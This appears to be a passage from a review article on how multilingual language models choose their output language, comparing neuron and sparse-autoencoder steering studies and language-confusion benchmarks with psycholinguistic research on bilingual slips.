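| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers still came out in English, Spanish or French after the researchers switched off those languages' neurons. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, fell back on languages in a slightly different order.

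These results suggest that a model has a ranking of languages rather than a single default. The ranking is confounded, though, because the questions were in English. Both the context and any default favoured English at the start, and the test can't separate their effects.

The ranking is also weak evidence about suppression. When the top candidate's score in a softmax falls far enough, the next candidate becomes the most probable, whether or not the first had been suppressing it. Distinguishing the two cases would again require comparing Spanish words with tokens that belong to no language.

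### Making Hindi the default

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) take the default theory furthest in *Neural FOXP2*. They propose that a small set of features determines a model's default language, and that other languages remain in the model but are "systematically suppressed" by the default unless something intervenes. This is the reverse of Green's account, in which speakers suppress their dominant language to use another.

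Saha and colleagues measured the default by giving Llama 3 8B prompts with no language instruction and looking at the first few tokens of the answer. They added up the probabilities of all Hindi tokens and subtracted those of all English tokens:

Δ*M* = *M*(Hindi) − *M*(English).

A value of −1 means all the probability is on English tokens, and +1 means it is all on Hindi tokens. The unaltered model scored −0.55.

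They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active on Hindi than on English text with the same meaning, and that shifted probability towards Hindi when the researchers increased them. The edit changes only these features, in a limited range of layers. One part of it adds the typical difference between Hindi and English activity. The other part reduces the features' activity along a direction that Saha and colleagues call an English attractor. If *z* is the list of feature activities and *e* is the attractor, this second part is

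−*β* (*z*·*e* / |*e*|²) *e*,

where *β* sets how much of the attractor to remove. With *β* = 1, nothing is left along that direction.

| Intervention | Δ*M* for Hindi |
|---|---|
| None | −0.55 |
| Random features | −0.49 |
| Same edit in other layers | −0.34 |
| Instruction to answer in Hindi | −0.23 |
| Full edit | +0.30 |

Spanish went from −0.52 to +0.30 in the same way. Making Hindi the default barely increased Spanish, so the edit isn't a general switch away from English. Performance on other tasks hardly changed. Random features had only a weak effect, so the choice of features matters. These results are good evidence that researchers can change a default without retraining the model.

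This result is much weaker evidence that the model had been suppressing Hindi. Δ*M* rises whether Hindi gains or English loses, and since probabilities sum to 1, raising Hindi's probability tends to lower English's. The most useful comparison would be the same edit without its negative part, but Saha and colleagues don't publish that comparison. The attractor is also an odd measure of English, because it is the average activity of the selected Hindi features on prompts with no language instruction. It could therefore capture other things those prompts have in common.

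Saha and colleagues describe their results both as recovering suppressed capacity and as amplifying a channel that the model underuses. The second description is closer to routing. They don't expect the method to work for languages that the model has hardly learned.

### Leaving the default without suppressing it

Harrasse and colleagues trained one model on equal parts of four languages, none of them English, and it formed the same kind of shared space as the other models. Even in the model trained on 90% English, the circuits for some sentences had no English cluster in the late layers.

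The experiment by Harrasse and colleagues is strong evidence against the claim that a shared space must be an English space, but weaker evidence against the claim that English-heavy models have a default language, because a model trained on equal amounts of data in each language had no obvious reason to develop one. Harrasse and colleagues also measured how features are spread across languages, which doesn't reveal which language the model writes in when the target language is unclear. The experiment does suggest that overriding a default can't fully explain language selection, since a model without a dominant language still has to continue French text in French.

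A model that does have a default language could also switch away from it by boosting words in the target language, as in the earlier example of adding 3 to the logit of "grand". The default then makes French harder to produce, in that it needs a larger boost than English, but the model does not suppress the English word.

Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in a different language without telling it to. They succeeded in up to 43% of cases when they only added activity to the target language's neurons, and in up to 55% when they also switched off the neurons of the question's language.

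Boosting the target language was therefore enough in many cases, even though the question favored its own language. Deactivation clearly helped, but the model may not do anything similar on its own. If the German neurons normally promote German words, switching them off removes a boost that came from the German question. A model that routes its meaning to French might never activate those neurons strongly.

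## What neurons and features tied to one language do

Gurgurov and colleagues changed the language of Llama 3.1 8B's answers by adding activity to neurons that are normally active on text in one language. If a model has such neurons for French, they might help it select French by raising the scores of French words, as routing requires, or by lowering the scores of words in other languages, as suppression requires. They might also do both, like the Romance feature in Claude, which promotes the French word for "large" and suppresses the English one.

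Researchers have mostly tested whether a model needs the neurons tied to a language in order to use that language, and it usually does. It is much harder to tell from these experiments whether the neurons promote or suppress a language, partly because of how researchers choose which neurons to study.

### Neurons that are active in one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which many later studies have adopted. They ran text in seven languages through a model and counted a neuron as active on a token if its activation was above zero. If *p*ₖ is the share of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron is active, the first step is to rescale these shares so that they sum to 1:

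*p*′ₖ = *p*ₖ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ.

The score is then the entropy

LAPE = −Σₖ *p*′ₖ log *p*′ₖ,

which is low if the neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. With seven languages, it can't exceed log 7, or about 1.95.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.72, gives a *p*′ of 0.83 for French and 0.028 for each of the others. French contributes 0.15 to the entropy and the other languages contribute 0.10 each, for a total score of 0.75. The table compares this neuron with two others.

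| Invented neuron | Active on French | Active on each other language | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60% | 2% | 0.75 |
| Unselective | 60% | 50% | 1.94 |
| Active on everything except French | 2% | 60% | 1.82 |

Rescaling discards how active the neuron is overall. A neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of tokens in each other language would also score 0.75, although it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and required each to be active often enough in at least one language, which in the largest Llama 2 model meant on more than 51.5% of tokens.

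The last neuron in the table distinguishes French from other languages almost as sharply as the first, but LAPE would very probably miss it because its score is close to the maximum. LAPE could therefore miss a neuron that suppresses French words whenever another language is the target, since such a neuron might have the same activation pattern and be inactive only when the target is French.

Tang and colleagues (2024) identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Setting one language's neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on most others. They also had GPT-4 rate the model's written answers from 1 to 10, and these ratings showed more harm to other languages.

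| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62, slightly more than it lowered the Spanish score. Neurons are therefore language-specific only to a degree, at least for closely related languages. Chinese and Japanese also shared about a quarter of their neurons, probably because the two languages share characters.

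In one example, the model without its Simplified Chinese neurons was asked in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on top of Mount Everest. It answered in Traditional characters mixed with English phrases. It could still write about the mountain but could no longer keep to Simplified Chinese. The switch to English doesn't show whether the missing neurons had been supporting Chinese or suppressing English.

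Some of these findings about Llama 2 have not carried over to newer models. Tang and colleagues found its language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers, with about 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th. Gurgurov and colleagues found few in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where most were between layers 17 and 28 of 32. Mistral Nemo and the Aya Expanse models had a similar pattern. In these newer models, the neurons are in roughly the right place to turn a meaning into words, but a late neuron could just as well be suppressing words from the wrong language.

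### Neurons that are quiet in one language

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) used a method that can find neurons like the last one in the LAPE table. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and recorded each neuron's average activation on every text. To find French neurons, they used average precision to measure how well each neuron's activation predicted whether a text was French.

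A neuron's average precision for French is calculated by ranking all 3,000 texts from its highest activation to its lowest. At each French text, one calculates what fraction of the texts so far are French, and then averages those fractions. The average precision is 1 if all 500 French texts come first and about 0.09 if they all come last. A random order gives about 0.17, because a sixth of the texts are French. Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, reasoning that a neuron that is reliably less active on French texts is also informative about French.

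They then fixed the chosen neurons at their median activation on text in the target language and let the model write without a prompt. The table gives the percentage of generated texts that were in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No change | Highest 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
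| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

XGLM and BLOOM were trained on a broader mix of languages than Llama 2, whose training data was mostly English. In BLOOM, holding the quiet neurons at fixed values worked slightly better on average than doing the same to the active ones, but the difference was much larger for Chinese. BLOOM produced Chinese in 6% of texts with no change, 89% with the lowest 1,000 neurons fixed, and 1% with the highest 1,000 fixed.

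This makes suppression plausible, because holding a neuron at the low level it has in Chinese text might stop it from suppressing Chinese words. However, the neuron might normally promote English or French words instead, in which case holding it low would only remove that boost. Kojima and colleagues measured the language of the finished text, which would change either way.

Both of these methods reduce a neuron's behaviour to a single number per language or per text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), from September 2026, compares the full range of a neuron's activations instead. If *p*ₖ(*v*) is how often the neuron takes the value *v* on text in language *k*, the overlap between languages *k* and *l* is

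*S*ₖₗ = ∫ min(*p*ₖ(*v*), *p*ₗ(*v*)) d*v*.

Overlap ranges from 0 for completely separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. If a neuron's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on French text and from 0.8 to 1.8 on German text, the overlap is 0.2, so its activation is usually enough to tell the languages apart. LAPE would not detect this difference, because the neuron is above zero on every token in both languages.

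The method divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least. It keeps the neuron if no language in one group overlaps with any language in the other by more than a set limit, which was about 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B. It then assigns the neuron to the smaller group, which may contain one or more languages.

To test these neurons, the researchers replaced each one's activation with its average on the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the loss on the neurons' own language by an average of 1.2, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token was divided by about 3.3. The loss on other languages rose by 0.006. When the researchers moved randomly chosen neurons by a comparable distance, the loss rose by only 0.013 in any language, so the damage depends on which neurons they changed. Accuracy on a reading test fell by 4.9 percentage points in the target language and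 stayed the same in the others. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 points in the others.

LAPE identified 61 English neurons in this model, and replacing their activations had almost no effect. The new method identified 188, and replacing their activations cut the probability of the correct English token by a factor of more than four. The average activation of these 188 neurons was 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages. Many of the neurons that best identify English are therefore active on other languages but not on English.

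Setting the same 188 neurons to zero had almost no effect because they were already near zero on English text. Ablating a neuron this way can therefore fail to show that it is important if its value is normally near zero in the language being tested.

The finding also complicates the argument that a dominant language needs fewer neurons. Tang and colleagues suggested this after finding only 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. At least part of the shortage seems to come from the method. In Llama 3.1 8B, English has 188 neurons, which is still well below French (780) but close to Vietnamese (199) and Japanese (247).

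Only 27 neurons were tied to Chinese alone, and replacing their activations had no measurable effect. Most of the neurons tied to Chinese were also tied to other languages, including 232 shared only with Japanese. Replacing the activations of those 232 raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

### Features that are active in one language

Other researchers look for language features with sparse autoencoders instead of studying single neurons. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored each feature by its average activity on one language minus its average activity on nine others. For most languages, one feature in each layer scored clearly higher than the rest.

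Removing a feature meant subtracting the part of the model's vector that pointed in the feature's direction, much as Saha and colleagues did with their English attractor. Removing a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected other languages far less. There were exceptions in six layers of the smallest model, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so removing the French pair also harmed Spanish.

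In some layers, removing both French features damaged the model's French more than the two separate removals combined. This is probably because the features are redundant. If either one is enough to keep the model writing French, most of the damage appears only when both are removed. Gandikota and colleagues found something similar with the attention heads that carry information about Chinese. A researcher who removes features one at a time could therefore underestimate how much each one matters.

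Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to features and called the result SAE-LAPE. They set stricter conditions because features are active much less often than neurons. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in its language, and its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half its highest rate. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met these conditions, mostly in the middle and late layers.

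Andrylie and colleagues also multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Features in early layers promoted general tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, while those in deeper layers increasingly promoted tokens in their own language. This is some of the most direct evidence that language features make words in the target language more likely. But like the similar test on language heads, it leaves out any tokens that a feature suppresses.

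Some features tied to one language also respond to related topics or to other languages. Two Korean features respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai feature responds to the word "Thailand". One supposedly Turkish feature is also active on verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. Changing all of a language's features at once may therefore change the topic or style of a text as well as its language.

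The features an autoencoder can find also depend on its training text, which has usually been mostly English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared pairs of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that were identical except that one was trained on English text and the other on text in several languages. It used them to steer translations and summaries into a chosen language. The multilingual autoencoders gave better control of the language and better text in Gemma, but in Llama the gains were smaller and mostly in the quality of the text.

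The study also proposes a way to choose the layer in advance, where earlier work had relied on trial and error. At each layer, every language has a vector, namely its average feature activity minus the average for the other languages. The researchers calculate how strongly each pair of these vectors correlates, and then how much of the whole pattern a single shared direction explains:

*f* = *λ*₁ / Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ,

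where the *λ*s are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and *λ*₁ is the largest. If all the vectors were the same, *f* would be 1. If 21 languages had completely uncorrelated vectors, it would be 1/21. The remainder, 1 − *f*, measures how separate the languages are, and the rule is to steer where the two are balanced. It picks layers where the model has both a shared representation and a way to tell languages apart, which are also the two things a routing model would need to combine. Still, steering could work well at such a layer whether the language signal boosts words or suppresses them.

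An autoencoder trained on English might have no feature for a mechanism that suppresses Vietnamese words, so a researcher using it to look for suppression could easily conclude that no such mechanism exists.

### Turning languages off and on

To make a model answer an English question in French, a researcher can switch off its English neurons or features, turn up the French ones, or do both. Each intervention can work whether these units normally boost their own language or suppress others. To find out which they do, the researcher has to compare the scores of English "large" and French "grand" with those of tokens that belong to no language, such as line breaks and digits. The table shows how the two words' scores should move relative to those tokens.

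| Intervention | If units boost their own language | If units suppress other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off English | "Large" falls | "Grand" rises |
| Turn up French | "Grand" rises | "Large" falls |
| Do both | "Large" falls and "grand" rises | "Large" falls and "grand" rises |

The predictions differ only when each intervention is used alone. Combining the two usually changes the output language most reliably, but it is the least informative about how a model selects a language.

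Switching a language off is the most useful of these for learning what a model does by itself, because the units stay at their natural level until the researcher removes them. In the fallback test, however, Gurgurov and colleagues recorded only the language of the answers.

The ablations by Tang and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues do not show whether a language's units suppress other languages or only support their own. Both groups switched off a language's units while the model was processing text in that language, which is a good way to test for suppression. If French units suppress English, removing them during a French prompt should make the English word "large" more likely relative to language-neutral tokens such as line breaks. But both groups measured how well the model predicted the text, and that gets worse whether the ablation weakens support for the French word "grand" or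 lifts suppression of "large".

**Turning up a language's units** tests whether they are enough to make a model use that language. Tang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B questions in a language and raised the activity of that language's neurons to their average level for text in it. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French, so this could be a way to fix models that drift into English. The answers also got slightly better in five of the six languages and slightly worse in Vietnamese.

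Gurgurov and colleagues compared ways of doing this when the question was in a different language from the one they wanted. Their preferred method adds a neuron's average activation on the target language, *b*ᵢ, to whatever activation *a*ᵢ it already has:

*a*ᵢ ← *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ.

They switched off the language of the question by multiplying its neurons' activations by zero. They call the two operations language arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language when they used the most selective 5% of neurons. For the last row, they instead added a vector equal to the average for the target language minus the average for other languages.

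| Method | Turn up the target | Also switch off the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the activation | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Replace the activation | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| Add a difference vector | 37.5 | 51.2 |

Adding to a neuron's activation probably works better than replacing it because adding preserves the information about the sentence that the activation already carried. The difference vector doesn't isolate the effect of strengthening one language, because it also subtracts the other languages' activity. Output in Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German was relatively easy to induce, while output in languages with less training data was harder.

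When Gurgurov and colleagues amplified the neurons of the language in use or a close relative, performance on translation, question answering and two kinds of comprehension test mostly improved or stayed the same. Mondal and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit. In the newer study, performance in Hindi and Urdu improved whichever language's neurons the researchers amplified. If those neurons only selected a language, amplifying the wrong ones should have hurt performance, so some of them must also do something else.

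Andrylie and colleagues found an asymmetry when they changed all of a language's features together. Turning French features down mainly harms French text, while turning them up hardly affects French text but can badly disrupt text in other languages. This disruption could come from suppressing those languages or from boosting French words, which would also make German words less probable.

Some texts that Llama 3.2 1B wrote under this treatment provide better evidence. With its German features turned up, the model wrote Python code with the commands in English and the message to the user in German. If the German features strongly suppressed every English token, they should have disrupted "print" and "if" as well. This evidence is still weak, because hardly anything other than "if" can begin a condition in Python, so the model might produce it even under considerable suppression. Stronger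 steering produced the target language more often but also made the text more incoherent.

Researchers often **boost the target language and suppress the source language together**, even when they don't describe it that way. Deng and colleagues steered with a vector that adds the target language's average activity and subtracts the source language's. They then restricted the vector to tokens where the source language's features were active. With this restriction, Llama 3.1 8B continued texts in Chinese 91% of the time, up from 77%, but the rate for Thai fell from 88% to 78%. The restricted version also usually did less harm to the model's predictions in other languages.

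Shifting a single feature can be enough to change a model's output language. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 500 English prompts to Gemma 2 9B and shifted one feature in one layer. With the best feature for each language, the output was Chinese in 98% of cases, Japanese in 94%, Spanish in 89% and French in 85%. The Chinese continuations were as close in meaning to the prompts, by an automatic measure, as two ordinary English continuations were to each other. The French continuations were somewhat less close.

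This is impressive control, but it is hard to say whether it came from strengthening the target language or suppressing English. Chou and colleagues chose the features whose activity differed most between English and the target language, in either direction, and shifted each one by that difference. The best feature for French could be one that French text activates, which they turned up, or one that English text activates, which they turned down.

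### Suppression by the researcher and by the model

Setting English neurons to zero suppresses English, but it doesn't show that the model suppresses English when it writes French without intervention, since those neurons may already be inactive on French text. To show natural suppression, researchers have to find a part of the model that is active without intervention and that lowers the scores of words, or the activation of features that promote them, below the level they would otherwise reach.

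Deng and colleagues observed something similar when they replaced the noun at the end of Spanish sentences with its French or Korean translation. The French features were less active on a French noun in this position than on the same noun by itself, and the Spanish features were more active. The effect was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The drop in the French features occurred without anyone altering the model.

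It still isn't clear that anything suppressed the French features. A French noun in a Spanish sentence could activate them less than the same noun alone because most of the evidence in the sentence points to Spanish. Suppression would require a negative connection, for instance from a Spanish feature to a French one, and Deng and colleagues did not look for connections. They also measured how the model processes a word it has read, which may differ from how it chooses a word to write.

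Even a high positive activation on French text doesn't by itself show that a neuron boosts French. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a second number, which the model calculates from the same input and which can be negative. Most studies record only the activation. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the activation is above zero about a quarter of the time, but the product is positive almost exactly half the time. A neuron could therefore be active throughout a French text and still make "grand" more likely at one position and less likely at another. These figures are averages over all neurons, so language-specific ones may be more consistent.

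The same study is probably the best lead on natural suppression. The researchers divided the English neurons of Llama 3.1 8B into those with a positive average on English text and those with a negative one. They steered the model between English and six other languages by setting the source language's neurons to their average on other languages and the target language's neurons to their average on the target. The table gives the average share of outputs in the intended language.

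| English neurons used | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on English (68 neurons) | 15% | 96% |
| Negative on English (all) | 75% | 71% |
| Negative on English (best 68) | 76% | 43% |

Changing the positive neurons was effective for making the model produce English, but had little effect when the goal was to switch from English to another language. That switch required changing the negative neurons, generally by raising their activations to the levels they have on other languages. The model therefore contains neurons that are less active in English than in other languages and that help move the output away from English.

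This is how the neurons would behave if the model overrides an English default by suppressing it. They would be active whenever the target language isn't English, and they would lower the scores of English words. But they could also be raising the scores of words in the other languages, or passing on the information that the text isn't English to later layers, which then select the language. The researchers identified the language of the output but didn't look at the scores of individual words, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

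Researchers have also reported neurons in the late layers of language models that suppress predictions by lowering the scores of particular tokens. These neurons are the obvious candidates for Green's kind of inhibition, since they act on words that already have high scores. None of the studies of language-specific neurons and features covered here tests whether such neurons suppress words according to their language. The most direct evidence of natural suppression is still the negative connections in Claude's antonym circuit, which come from the graph of a single prompt.

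The missing experiment is fairly simple. It would measure how each neuron in the late layers changes the scores of English words, French words and digits, using the neuron's full contribution rather than only its activation. If some neurons lower the scores of English words relative to digits while the model writes French, the next step would be to switch them off and see whether the English scores recover. Neurons with low activation on English text would be a good place to start.

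## What slips into the wrong language show

If neurons in a model's late layers suppress English words while it writes French, English should slip in when that suppression fails. If the model instead selects French by raising the scores of French words, English should slip in when the increase is too small. As with the ablations in the earlier example, both failures can produce the same scores. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare a slip with a sentence that came out right, and check whether the English word's score has risen or the French word's score has fallen relative to tokens that belong to no language.

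Psychologists can't read such scores off a human speaker. They have to work from which words slip, how often, and in which direction.

### Slips in bilingual speech

*Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* follows Green in treating a slip as a failure of control. It distinguishes slips from code-switching, in which the speaker changes language on purpose, and notes that fatigue and stress make slips more common.

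Quinn, Ferreira and Gollan note in *Language switches can be monitored but not fully controlled* (2026) that the Dutch learners slipped into Dutch on roughly one in 180 words of their English, mostly on function words such as determiners, prepositions and pronouns. The stronger language was intruding on the weaker one. A failure to suppress Dutch would explain this, but so would weak activation of English words that the learners had not practised much.

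Slips this rare are hard to study, so Tamar Gollan and her colleagues provoke them by having bilinguals read aloud paragraphs that mix two languages. Readers sometimes replace a written word with its translation, such as saying "pero" for "but". In *Multiple Levels of Bilingual Language Control*, 32 Spanish-English bilinguals made these slips almost only in mixed paragraphs. They slipped mostly on function words, and most often when the written word belonged to their dominant language.

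An English-dominant reader is therefore more likely to read "but" aloud as "pero" than "pero" as "but", so the weaker language slips in more often. Quinn and colleagues found the same with 48 English-dominant students, most of whom had learned Spanish first. Each mixed paragraph had about 200 words, all in one language except for ten in the other. The table shows how often readers replaced those ten words, not counting slips they corrected mid-word.

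| Written word | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| English (dominant) | 30% | 6% |
| Spanish | 7% | 1% |

On the inhibition account, someone reading aloud in Spanish suppresses English, and English is still suppressed when an English word comes up. If so, these slips are a sign of too much suppression. Goldrick and Gollan, in *Inhibitory control of the dominant language* (2023), propose that people who have to mix languages try to make both equally easy to use, and often overshoot.

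The difficulty of Spanish paragraphs can't be the whole reason for the pattern in the table. Every English word in the table interrupted a Spanish paragraph, the harder kind for these readers. To separate the effect of the word's language from that difficulty, Goldrick and Gollan wrote paragraphs that switched back and forth often, with about 30% of the words in the second language. Their 48 readers produced 607 slips, between 2 and 37 each. English words were more vulnerable whether the switch left the paragraph's main language or returned to it.

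Readers also slipped on words that needed no switch, though less often (0.32% of the time, against 1.97% on switch words). In paragraphs written mainly in Spanish, 37.5% of readers slipped at least once on a non-switch English word and 16.7% on a Spanish one, even though Spanish words were far more common. In mainly English paragraphs the figures were 56.2% and 22.9%, but most of the words were English, and the slip rate per word didn't differ reliably between the two languages. The evidence that suppression covers the whole task, rather than only the switches, is therefore good for Spanish paragraphs and weaker for English ones.

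Quinn and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes and found no sign that people slip because they skim words in their stronger language and miss the switch. When readers produced an English function word correctly, they had looked back at it about 40% of the time, roughly twice as often as at English content words or Spanish function words. Most of these looks came before they spoke, so they seemed to be checking the words they slipped on most. They corrected only 21 of 310 slips on English function words partway through, compared with 37 of 98 on English content words.

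Grammar probably explains why function words slip into the wrong language so often. On a common view, speakers retrieve them automatically while building a sentence, so in a Spanish sentence a reader retrieves "la" before processing the written "the". In the 2014 experiment, function words slipped most when they didn't belong to the language that set the word order. Gollan and Goldrick (2018) found that these slips were most common when the text switched languages for a single word. In earlier work with young and older readers, they found that frequent switching increased slips only when the switches were ungrammatical.

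This part of the pattern looks more like routing. The sentence being produced leads to words in one language, and a slip occurs when that process continues after the text switches to the other. But grammar doesn't explain why English words slip more than Spanish ones in both kinds of paragraph. Something must also favour Spanish, either by suppressing English or by boosting Spanish.

### Choosing the wrong language from the start

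Reading aloud may be a poor test of how people choose words. Zheng, Roelofs and Lemhöfer point out in *Language Selection Contributes to Intrusion Errors in Speaking* (2019) that people can read made-up words aloud, so reading need not involve selecting a word from its meaning. In *Competition for selection drives the nature of bilingual language control* (2025), 48 English-dominant bilinguals switched languages on single words, and their dominance reversed when they named pictures but not when they read. Slips in paragraphs may therefore depend on something that connected text adds, such as grammar.

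In their first experiment, Zheng and colleagues instead had 20 Dutch speakers name pictures in English or Dutch, depending on where each picture appeared on the screen. Two locations stood for "school", where they had to speak English, and two for "home", where they had to speak Dutch. Next to the picture was a cartoon character they had learned to associate with one of the languages, which sometimes matched the language of the location and sometimes didn't. In a second experiment, the participants heard background speech in the right or the wrong language.

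Both mismatches led to more slips. Zheng and colleagues looked only at trials where the language stayed the same, because words from the other language should be least active then. They concluded that speakers sometimes select the wrong language while preparing the message. Someone who says "fiets" for "bike" for this reason has targeted Dutch by mistake and then found the right Dutch word by the normal process. Suppression has not failed, and no word was activated too weakly. The result with the cartoon character is better evidence for this, since background speech in Dutch could also activate Dutch words directly.

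### How often models slip

Unintended switching in a model means output in a language that nobody asked for. It can affect a whole answer, one line or a single word. Marchisio and colleagues (2024) named the problem language confusion and built a benchmark for it with prompts in 15 languages. They found that even leading models sometimes produced the wrong language, and that English-centred models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral did so most.

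Nie, Schmid and Schütze, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), tested Llama 3 8B on the part of the benchmark where the answer should be in the same language as the question. Every line was in the right language in 99.5% of the model's English answers, 73% of its Spanish ones, 14% of its Japanese ones and 8% of its Hindi ones. The average across all 15 languages was 36.5%. A version trained further on multilingual conversations averaged 96.8%, so the problem depends heavily on training.

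Later models do much better but still slip. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), had models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters and counted the answers that contained any characters from the wrong script.

| Model | Answers with Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with Latin letters |
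|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These models are all from 2025. The better ones slip far less than Dutch learners of English. Most of the models' rates are similar to the learners' half a percent, but the models' rates are per answer and the learners' is per word. The test can't detect a slip between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English.

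Models tend to slip into languages with a lot of training text. Llama 3 8B switched mostly to English. *SASFT* (2025) looked for switches into Chinese in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families and found them in several, especially when the answer should have been in Thai or Arabic.

The Dutch learners also slipped in this direction, whereas bilinguals reading mixed paragraphs slip in the opposite one. These results don't rule out that models over-suppress their dominant language, because the benchmarks mostly require one language throughout, and bilinguals slip the other way mainly when they have to mix languages. A fairer test would have a model copy or translate text that changes language every few words, and check whether English words turn into Thai more often than Thai words turn into English.

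Models and bilinguals may also slip on different kinds of words. Bilinguals slip mostly on function words, but Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem in models with a Korean sentence in which a content word, the English noun "yard", takes a Korean grammatical ending and the Korean grammar stays intact. One example can't establish a pattern, but it fits Schut and colleagues' finding that English surfaced inside models before they produced nouns but not before they produced words like "le".

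### Confusion points

Nie and colleagues call the position of the first token in the wrong language a confusion point. They replaced that one token with the token that the multilingual version of Llama 3 8B would have produced, then let the original model continue. The share of answers entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. Much of the apparently lasting loss of control is therefore the model continuing in the language of the preceding text, which by then includes an English word.

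They then looked at the model's layers just before each confusion point in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese answers, using the tuned lens to find the ten most likely tokens at every layer. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the model was about to slip. When the answer stayed in the right language, tokens in that language rose steeply in the last few layers and overtook the English ones. Before a slip, tokens in the right language lagged behind the English ones, which stayed dominant or even became more common.

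Nie and colleagues describe this as a failed transition from the model's conceptual space to the target language, which suggests failed routing, but the measurement can't distinguish that from a failure to suppress English. The list holds only ten tokens, so an English token can displace a Turkish one either because nothing suppressed the English token or because the Turkish token was weak. The tuned lens is also biased towards the language of the final output, which may exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

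Zhang and colleagues define a confusion point more broadly, as any position where the candidates for the next token include one in a different language from the previous token. In Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of these points. Always choosing the top-ranked token therefore reduced the share of answers with Chinese or Japanese characters only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.2%. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

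So the model nearly always has a suitable word available but gives it a score slightly too low for it to be chosen. This rules out one kind of routing failure, in which the meaning never reaches the target language. We still can't tell whether the right word's score was unusually low or the wrong word's was unusually high.

Part of the answer lies in the output matrix, which gives some languages a permanent advantage. The logit of token *i* is

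*z*ᵢ = *h* · *e*ᵢ = |*h*| |*e*ᵢ| cos *θ*ᵢ,

where *h* is the model's final vector, *e*ᵢ is the token's vector in the output matrix and *θ*ᵢ is the angle between them. The length of *h* is the same for every token, but the length of *e*ᵢ isn't. Suppose |*h*| is 10, and a Thai token has a length of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50, giving a logit of 5.0. A Chinese token that fits the final vector less well, with a cosine of 0.45, still wins if its length is 1.2, because its logit is 5.4.

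In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the longest 5% of all tokens, compared with 4.61% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in the remaining scripts. If length had nothing to do with language, each figure would be about 5%. At one confusion point, Zhang and colleagues divided each logit by the token's length, and the wrong-language tokens that had ranked highest dropped out of the top ten.

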